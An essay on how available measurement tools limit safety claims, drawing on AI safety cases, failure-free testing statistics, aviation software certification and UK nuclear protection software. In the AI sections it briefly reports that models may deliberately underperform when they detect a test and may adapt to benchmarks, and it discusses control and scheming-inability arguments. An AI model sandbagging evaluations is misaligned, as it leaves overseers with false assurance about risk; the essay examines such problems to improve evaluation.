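# How the Available Measurement Tools Shape AI Safety Claims

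## Safety claims, evidence and the gap between them

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a particular harm, or will cause it so rarely that people can accept the risk. Regulators rely on such claims to license reactors, airlines rely on them to fly aircraft, and companies now rely on them to release artificial intelligence (AI) models. The evidence comes from the tools available at the time, such as simulators, test suites, mathematical proofs and expert reviews. These tools answer some questions well and others barely at all. People may therefore make the claims their tools can support, which may not be the claims they need to make a decision.

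If a program runs through 10,000 tests without a failure, its makers might cite that result for any of four claims, which sound much alike in a press release but require different support. "No failure was seen" requires only honest record-keeping. "The system passed" also requires a pass mark fixed in advance and a reliable way to tell right responses from wrong ones. "It will not fail in use" is a prediction, so it requires tests that resemble the use, in numbers that reflect how much use is expected. "It cannot fail" covers every possible input, so it requires something like a proof unless the tests cover every possibility.

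### What a safety case contains

Engineers have a vocabulary for keeping these things apart. A claim is the statement someone wants others to accept. Evidence is the observable facts that support it. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is the part most easily left out. A safety case joins the three: Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. (In the notation known as claims-arguments-evidence, "argument" has a narrower sense, the justification that ties one claim to one piece of evidence.)

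Under this definition, a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, so it cannot end with "We tested with the best available methods", which describes a process. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in 10 million. The supporting evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and consultations with experts. No test produces a yearly probability of mass death, so the developer needs substantial further argument to connect this evidence to the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases may instead use a proxy for risk, such as a capability threshold that the model must stay below. The developer must then explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, and Buhl and colleagues want the objectives to move towards direct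 measures of risk as methods improve. They also report the standing criticism that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that they can give false assurance.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of an AI system into four types. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not do so given measures such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument holds that it would not do so even though it could. A deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

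Safety arguments so far have relied mostly on inability, the claim that a model cannot do the harmful thing, and they support that claim with proxy tasks. Testers cannot responsibly let terrorists try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they write a safer task, such as a set of questions about weapon development, and check whether the model fails it. Failure supports the claim only if a model that fails the task is also unable to do the real thing, the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and they have thought of roughly the same strategies as a determined attacker would. The test does not measure whether these conditions hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects on these grounds to a published case that rests almost entirely on behavioural tests.

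### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One success shows that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers must rule out every prompt, tool, training method and number of attempts that might have produced a success, and they have only tried some. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. In their best example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the cases in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the cases on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Only the elicitation had changed, meaning the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability.

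An ability score therefore depends partly on who ran the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, treating a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration. Models may also underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which would widen the gap further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

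Evidence can still support a claim that a model lacks an ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, which means training the model further on demonstrations of the task, to see whether a hidden ability appears. They also suggest showing a margin of safety, where the model fails even much easier versions of the task. A model that cannot manage the first step of a cyberattack is unlikely to complete the whole attack just because someone finds a better prompt. However, their example of a comfortable margin is GPT-2, a model from 2019, and they rate inability arguments as weak for systems capable enough to automate half of all cognitive work.

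### What a clean run of tests supports

For failures that strike at random there is an exact answer to how much a clean run is worth. Suppose a system fails on each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. It survives one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants to claim with confidence 1 − *a* that the failure chance is below *p* needs a run so long that a system with failure chance *p* would survive it with probability *a* at most. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *a* and solving gives

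*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 95% confidence *a* is 0.05, and for small *p* the result is close to 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, so the 10,000 clean tests in the opening example support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 3,300. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations, to use this rule.

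| Failure chance to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The requirement grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so this method is infeasible for aircraft software, which has failure targets of around one in a billion.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of the formula. A utility offered to demonstrate to its regulator that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which the reactor must shut down. With *p* = 0.001 and *a* = 0.01, ln(0.01) is −4.605 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005, so *n* comes to 4,603. The two sides settled on requiring 5,000 simulated demands with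 no failures. They could do so because they had already agreed that the simulator produced demands statistically like the real ones and that they could tell in each case whether the software had responded correctly. Independence was an idealisation, but a reasonable one because reactor demands tend to come far apart in time.

Passing such a test does not show that a system will never fail in use. Littlewood and Wright point out that 99% confidence in a bound leaves a 1% chance that the true failure rate is higher, possibly much higher. An operator wants to know the chance that the system will get through its next period of operation without failing. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely before testing, the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed after *n* tests without a failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 10,000 such tests, the chance is about 99% for the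 next 100 uses and about 50% for the next 10,000.

Earlier test failures also affect how much a clean run proves. A system that fails one time in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of completing 4,603 demands without failure, so a team that keeps retesting it will eventually get a clean run. If a failure occurs on the 1,000th demand, Littlewood and Wright calculate that the repaired software should complete 5,635 demands without failure, rather than the original 4,603.

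*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI models, which testers evaluate by sending harmful requests and counting the harmful replies. A model whose true rate of harmful output is 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of producing none in 10,000 tests. Even if a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely cited test set, the result only supports an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on its rate of harmful output. For harms that occur once in 100 requests, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and most of the public test sets Kaur examined are larger than that. But test sets of this size can miss rarer harms, which may well include the catastrophic ones.

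These figures assume independent tests. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, a long run without failures should, in some scenarios, eventually lower their confidence in the system, and a run with a few failures would have been more reassuring. Intuitively, a perfect record could also occur because all the tests fell in the same easy region.

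The most serious problem for predicting failures in use is that a test run with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input the testers supplied. If harmful failures are concentrated on inputs that are common in use but rare in the tests, that bound does not hold for use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the sets match what real attackers write.

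### The streetlight effect and drift

Social scientists use the term "streetlight effect" for searching where it is easy to look. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. For example, of the wild potato samples that botanists had collected in Bolivia, 60% came from near towns or roads, compared with the 22% expected from random sampling. In AI, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, the abstract of a talk, applies the term to researchers who ask a plain language model what it would do in imaginary situations, when the larger risk comes from agents, which are systems that can take those actions.

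Measuring only what the available tools can measure is sometimes sensible, but it is a mistake to then report that risks the tools didn't measure are absent. Here, the "needed claim" means the statement that a decision depends on, for example "this model will not help cause a mass-casualty attack". "Drift" is a move from the needed claim to a nearby claim that the available tools can support, such as "this model scored below the experts on a set of biology questions".

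Drift differs from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) traces how this happens to AI benchmarks as developers, and the models themselves, adapt to the test. In drift, the claim based on a measurement changes, which can happen even when the measurement is accurate and nobody has gamed it.

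People who cannot measure the claim they need have three options, and the first is to replace it with one they can measure, without saying so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how readers take results that hold in a narrow test setting as evidence of broader safety, until benchmark scores are used to justify deployment. The same substitution happens in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical research, singles out the phrase "the drug was safe" in trials that recorded no adverse events. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for such events, in how many patients, and for how long.

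They can also lower the claim openly. A laboratory with 520 clean prompts can publish the bound of 1 in 174. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish capability results as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions. Lowering the claim openly leaves a visible gap in the argument, which something else has to fill. The reactor software needed to meet only 1 in 1,000 because the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple backup system that used no software.

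Another option is to build a better measure. After thalidomide and similar failures, regulators came to demand drug trials large enough to detect the harms in question. For AI, a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In Kaur's illustrative figures, an expert attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But the measure closest to the needed claim may be the hardest to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics. A new test can also introduce its own drift if its makers choose it because it still gives usable scores.

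### Telling drift from other causes

A stated safety claim that changes when the tools change, while the hazard stays the same, is evidence that the tools shape the claim. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Its models then become too capable for the test to be informative, and the company revises the promise to cover whatever the replacement test measures, though pathogens are no less dangerous than before. This comparison is possible only if someone wrote down the needed claim before the results arrived, which is one reason Kaur wants developers to register harm categories and decision criteria in advance.

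Other causes can produce much the same pattern. A company under commercial pressure may soften a promise because it wants to release a product, with the worn-out test only providing the opportunity. We would then expect claims to soften around product launches whether or not any tool had changed, and to soften more often than they harden. The two causes can also interact, since, as Gasser and colleagues argue, competition shapes what gets measured.

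Honest caution could also explain why a safety claim was weakened. An engineer may learn from a better tool that the old claim never had adequate support, and should then weaken it. In that case, the documents should give the reason for the change, and the decision should change too, for example to a narrower release or an extra safeguard. If the claim is weakened but the decision stays the same, caution is a poor explanation.

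A real change in the system is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Clymer and colleagues expect that as models grow stronger, developers will move from arguing that a model is unable to cause harm to arguing that it is controlled, and then that it is trustworthy, because the inability claim stops being true. A developer who makes that move is responding to the hazard, so it is not drift. Yet a model strong enough to make an inability argument false is also strong enough to saturate the tests that supported it, so outside observers see both happen together. They can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the new argument addresses the original harm, with evidence that the safeguards stop it, or only a version of the harm for which a test happens to exist.

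## Aircraft software and the failure rate no test can show

Airliners depend on software for flight control, navigation and fuel management, and some software faults could cause a crash. US and European regulations require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. The guidance also gives a figure of about one failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) as an aid to engineering judgement.

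Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reconstructs where the number comes from. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, then there are 100 possible failures, none of which should occur in those 10 million hours. Each can therefore have a rate of no more than about one in a billion per hour. Recent types fly far more than this. In a fleet that flies a billion hours, a failure that just met the target would happen about once on average. Regulators have kept the number anyway, so it is best read as a rough translation of the claim they need, that no such failure will occur in the life of the fleet.

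### How long the test would take

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers at NASA or anywhere else would have to test to demonstrate such a rate. Their example is a system with a failure chance of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the mean time to failure is

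10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

Testers who run *n* copies at once and stop at the first failure should expect to wait 10¹⁰/*n* hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. Testers can also rarely afford more than 10 copies of a fault-tolerant flight system. Relaxing the target to 10⁻⁹ per hour divides every figure in the table by ten, which still leaves 114,000 years of testing for one copy.

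Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 16 days. Flight-control software receives 10 inputs a second or more, so there is little idle time to skip, and testers must also check whether each answer was right.

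These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one run to the next. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) think this assumption is usually unwarranted for software. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fail the next day.

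### Extrapolating from the bugs already removed

Reliability growth models are meant to be a shortcut for estimating failure rates. Software tends to improve as testers find and remove bugs, so the modeller fits a curve to the failure rates so far and extends it to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates implies that each repair divides the rate by about four.

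At 10 inputs a second, a 10-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the mission target requires a failure chance of no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would cause one failure in about 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

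For A1, then, the model cuts the wait by roughly two thirds compared with testing a single finished copy, but only if a line fitted to six data points still holds at failure rates over 200 billion times lower than the last point's. Nobody could check that without doing the testing the model was supposed to avoid.

### Separately written versions

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary parts. For example, three computers vote on each output, so the system fails only if two are wrong at once. Some software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification.

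Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli show that without the independence assumption, the hourly chance could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². The estimate could therefore be a million times too low if this assumption about how people make mistakes is wrong. Separate casings and power supplies make independence plausible when hardware wears out, but they don't stop two programmers from misunderstanding the same problem.

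In the best-known experiment on this, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, which found that three versions voting together were still five to nine times more reliable than one. That improvement is useful when a failure would have serious consequences, but if the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the improvement would have been several hundred times.

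Experiments can refute independence in unreliable software, but even better experiments can't confirm it at the reliability aircraft need. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would report a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli call this "a terrible bind", because people who want to use computers in life-critical systems must either accept a reliability target low enough to test or give up on showing by experiment that the software meets its target.

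### What certifiers ask for instead

Aviation engineers gave up on measuring the failure rate of software. They still set numerical targets for failures of the aircraft's systems, but for the software they follow DO-178B (1992) or its successor DO-178C (2011), guidelines published by the US standards body RTCA. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as documenting requirements, reviewing designs and tracing each test back to a requirement. The counts below come from Rushby's 2011 paper and from his slides, *Explaining Software Certification*.

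| Software level | Tolerable rate of the matching failure, per hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 |

Under DO-178B, moving from Level B to Level A adds one objective and more checking by people independent of the developers, for failures that must be 100 times rarer. No calculation links the added requirements to the lower failure rate. In a passage of DO-178C that Daniels and Tudor quote, RTCA warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and it offers no guidance on predicting reliability because it lacked confidence in the available methods. This is therefore drift that RTCA has disclosed. People may still see Level A listed beside 10⁻⁹, as it is here, and mistake the level for a measured rate.

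IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, does accept statistical evidence. Under its guidance, a system in continuous use needs 4.6 billion hours of operation without failure to support the top safety grade at 99% confidence. Few products will ever accumulate that many hours.

The one extra objective at Level A concerns modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it in terms of decisions, which are true-or-false expressions in the code, and conditions, the simple statements that make them up. Tests must make every decision and every condition come out both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. In a made-up example, software deploys the ground spoilers, wing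 panels that help an aircraft stop after landing, only if the left landing gear carries weight, the right one does too, and the pilot has armed the spoilers. Four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC for a decision with these three conditions.

| Test | Weight on left gear | Weight on right gear | Spoilers armed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | deploy |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | do not deploy |
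| 3 | yes | no | yes | do not deploy |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | do not deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear, so the left gear must have changed the result. Comparing test 1 with test 3 shows the effect of the right gear in the same way, and comparing test 1 with test 4 shows the effect of the arming switch. Level B requires only that the decision come out both ways, which tests 1 and 2 achieve by themselves. If a programmer left out the check on the right gear, those two tests would miss the error, but test 3 would catch it.

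A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as *n* + 1 tests. This difference matters because Hayhurst and colleagues report avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one decision. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

Testers must write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code they exercise, so gaps in coverage can also expose code that no requirement called for. But wrong code can still reach full coverage. If the software should switch something on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, and a program that wrongly waits until 10,000 passes both. Testers also choose these cases to exercise the code's structure, regardless of how often each situation comes up in flight, so nobody can turn a pass into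 a failure rate. Hayhurst and colleagues say that no one had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and that this is partly why the industry relies on coverage.

*Scientific Certification*, another set of slides by Rushby, gives the best short summary of the reasoning. When developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, their approach is to "show how hard we've tried", and they try harder for the critical parts. Rushby sees little evidence that more effort produces better software, and little about which efforts work. He advises weakening the claim instead of the evidence, and dealing with the resulting hazard elsewhere in the design. But he also defends records of process against the complaint that they reveal too little about the product. Without them, nobody could be sure that the code on the aircraft is the version that passed the tests, or that the tests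 came from the right requirements.

### Whether the process works

It is hard to tell whether the higher levels produce safer software, because companies do not publish the data. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public evidence on the defect rate of Level A software, on differences between the levels or on the value of any single objective. The one comparison the paper cites is a study of software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, which Andy German reported on in 2003. The study used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B.

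That result now looks weak. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a mailing list post, Daniels (2019) recalls leading one of the teams that did the analysis. Most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification, and the anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. A single contractor had written it for a supplier new to safety-critical software, and the certification reviewer rejected it. If the teams were mostly looking at unfinished software, we can infer very little from their counts about what the finished process achieves at either level.

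The accident record is much more encouraging. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Software had even prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths had once come from disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and warning systems had largely stopped these accidents.

Still, the record does not establish anything like 10⁻⁹. Rushby lists several incidents involving software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours, and he puts the overall failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. In one incident, in February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because two of its fuel computers were faulty. The system handed control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send any data, and the backups stayed off because the computers had not signaled that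 both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

DO-178B may not be the only reason for the good record either. Rushby also points to experienced manufacturers, slow-changing designs and thorough accident investigation, and worries that outsourcing is eroding some of these advantages. Daniels and Tudor are more confident, and treat nearly 30 years of service as evidence that meeting the objectives has been sufficient. This is slightly at odds with their argument against using service history as evidence for individual programs. A record built up across many programs is better evidence than one program's failure-free service, but relying on it still means assuming that future software will resemble past software.

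Bev Littlewood and Rushby have tried to explain how checks for correctness could support a claim about failures at all. Their idea is that assurance raises the probability that the software is free from faults, meaning that it will never cause a critical failure however long it flies. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating The Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of getting through *n* flights without failure as

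*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the probability that the software is fault-free and *q* is the chance that it fails on a given flight if it is faulty. The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first does not depend on *n*. If the assurance work justifies 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of a whole life without a critical software failure. Service history alone gives far less. The Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, and by Rushby's reckoning that record on its own supports only about an even chance of another 100 million.

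For the remaining 1%, in which the software is faulty and might fail often, the argument relies on a new aircraft type entering service slowly. Flight tests give confidence for the few aircraft flying in the first six months, experience from those months gives confidence for the next six, and the operator can ground the fleet if something goes wrong.

The argument still needs a value for *p*. Rushby and colleagues propose estimating it from how many comparable systems have never failed, or by asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail. Either is far more practical than a test lasting 100,000 years, but both were still proposals in 2014. Rushby also concedes that the argument supports the claim about the life of the fleet but not a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Taken literally, a rate that low would mean that almost no Level A system ever written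 contains a critical fault, which he finds hard to believe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Correct software can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered weight. This rule, much like the one in the spoiler example, would have passed the four tests in the table because it met its requirements.

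The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 (Daniels, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, 2020). Both aircraft had the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. According to Daniels and Tudor, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it move the stabiliser to its full nose-down position after a sensor failure.

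In *Correctness by Construction*, a 2020 mailing-list discussion, Daniels suggests that the engineers considered only a single activation of MCAS and missed the possibility that it would activate repeatedly. Another participant cites a Congressional report which found that Boeing had changed the conditions for activation without revisiting the hazard analysis. MSDN Magazine adds that MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of the aircraft to the airflow, and that each activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, although the documents given to the regulator showed 0.6.

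The software level depends on this earlier analysis. If engineers assume that pilots will recover from a malfunction, they can assign the software a lower level, which has fewer objectives to meet. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction* knew of no rule that requires engineers to revisit the level if trials show that pilots struggle to recover. Hampton and Daniels (2021) report in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* that the US regulator cleared the 737 MAX to fly again after 20 months.

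The accidents also show how much a safety record depends on its wording. In 2014 Daniels wrote that no loss of an aircraft in passenger service had been ascribed to software failure. In 2022 Daniels and Tudor wrote that none had been ascribed to DO-178 software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Daniels had already drawn this distinction in 2014, using Warsaw as the example, so the later wording did not hide it. But passengers need the broader statement to be true, and the narrower one covers only what DO-178 checks.

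Daniels and Tudor want engineers to write requirements in formal languages so that tools can check them for gaps and contradictions. This would help with some errors, but a tool would find no contradiction in a rule that pushes the nose down whenever one sensor reads too high. Somebody still has to ask what the aircraft will do if the sensor is wrong, and if it stays wrong.

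## Nuclear protection software and the official limit on reliability claims

A reactor protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure. If they reach dangerous levels, it shuts the reactor down and starts equipment such as emergency cooling. Unlike flight-control software, which has to work continuously, it spends nearly all its time waiting. Engineers therefore state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. A target of 10⁻⁴ allows one failure in 10,000 demands. Testers can just about check that, but Butler and Finelli showed that they cannot check aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

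Aviation certifiers responded to this problem by not assigning failure rates to software. British nuclear regulators still use failure rates, but they limit how low a rate anyone may claim.

### The limits and the tests behind them

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives 10⁻⁴ as the best probability of failure on demand that an operator can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The default is about 3 × 10⁻¹, or nearly one failure in three demands, and an operator must make a robust case to claim anything better. ONR chose this default so that a claim of 10⁻¹ would clearly fall under its full procedure for justifying software.

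How far an operator can go beyond the default depends on the system's safety class. Class 1 systems are the main means of performing the most important safety functions.

| Safety class | Failure probability ONR initially accepts | Best claim with a stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

Under the default, four minor systems with claims of 3 × 10⁻¹ each could reach a combined claim of about 8 × 10⁻³ without anyone having to justify the individual claims. ONR therefore tells inspectors to allow such a group a combined claim of about 10⁻¹ at best.

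The 10⁻⁴ limit is a judgement that takes account of factors such as complexity, rather than the result of a calculation, but it is also close to the most that testing can support. By the formula for failure-free tests, 99% confidence in 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, 10⁻⁴ about 46,000 and 10⁻⁵ about 460,000. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, including the time to reset the system, one test rig would need about a month to support 10⁻³, 11 months for 10⁻⁴ and nearly nine years for 10⁻⁵.

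The simulated demands must also resemble real ones, and every test must start with the system in the same state. ONR warns that much of the effort goes into specifying the demands and building the equipment to run them.

The number also depends on the confidence level attached to it. For a plant's overall risk analysis, engineers typically use best estimates with 50% confidence, and at that level about 7,000 failure-free tests are enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁴. With 46,000 failure-free tests, they could claim either 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 50%. Quoting the smaller number without its confidence level makes the same evidence look almost seven times better. ONR may accept a figure below 10⁻⁴ in the risk analysis, but not as the claim for the system itself.

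### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has two protection systems. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, plus a similar amount of configuration data. The secondary system is much simpler and uses hard-wired electronics instead of software. In 1991 a minister told the UK Parliament that inspectors would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

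*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) first gives the requirement for the primary system as 10⁻³, but later explains that it was originally 10⁻⁴. The experts who assessed the software agreed that the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was sufficient.

Analysts examined the code with MALPAS, a tool that checks a program's properties without running it. This was the largest exercise of its type that anyone had attempted, but some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed. The testing before licensing was also intensive, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. Statistical testing came only after the licence. When the regulator accepted 10⁻³, that figure was therefore still an expert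 judgement, more believable than 10⁻⁴ but also unmeasured.

Littlewood gives no details of the plant's re-examination, so it is hard to rule out that the weaker number was accepted because it was needed. Still, the shortfall was explicit, and somebody had to show that the rest of the plant could make up for it. Nobody would have had to check this if the experts had simply kept 10⁻⁴ and cited the size of the MALPAS exercise.

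ONR gives the overall protection requirement for Sizewell B as 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex computer systems fail independently. It therefore expects a simple hardware backup when a function needs better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. It will consider two different computer systems instead, but only as a special case.

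Littlewood describes a more cautious way to combine the two systems. Suppose that the secondary either is perfect, so that it never fails, or has some flaw. Assume the worst about a flawed one, that it fails on every demand that defeats the primary. If the chance that the primary fails is the same whether or not the secondary has a flaw, then

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary is flawed).

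This still assumes independence, but of a more plausible kind. Two systems may well fail on the same difficult demand, whereas the presence of a flaw in the secondary's design does not vary from one demand to the next. In Littlewood's example, a primary with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a 1% chance of a flaw in the secondary give a combined figure of 10⁻⁶. With Sizewell's primary at 10⁻³, however, reaching 10⁻⁷ would require 99.99% confidence that the secondary was perfect, which is a demanding standard even for a simple system.

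### The 1998 rule

In 1995 an official advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group, chaired by Littlewood, to look at computers in safety-critical roles. Its 1998 report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), concludes that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not require more.

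The group's rule reverses the usual order of work, in which the analysis of the plant produces a target and the software team has to find evidence that the software meets it. Under the rule, designers first ask what evidence they could get, then find another way to provide the rest of the safety the plant needs. They cannot do so by having several teams write separate programs and multiplying the programs' failure rates, because the group found claims of extreme reliability based on complete independence "not believable".

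The group thought computers could make plants safer, for example through more sophisticated monitoring, but it was concerned about the gap between how well software works and how well anyone can show in advance that it will work. It said that showing that software will work had often been "difficult and expensive" at the time of licensing, and it wanted the organisations involved in Sizewell B to record their experience while memories were fresh.

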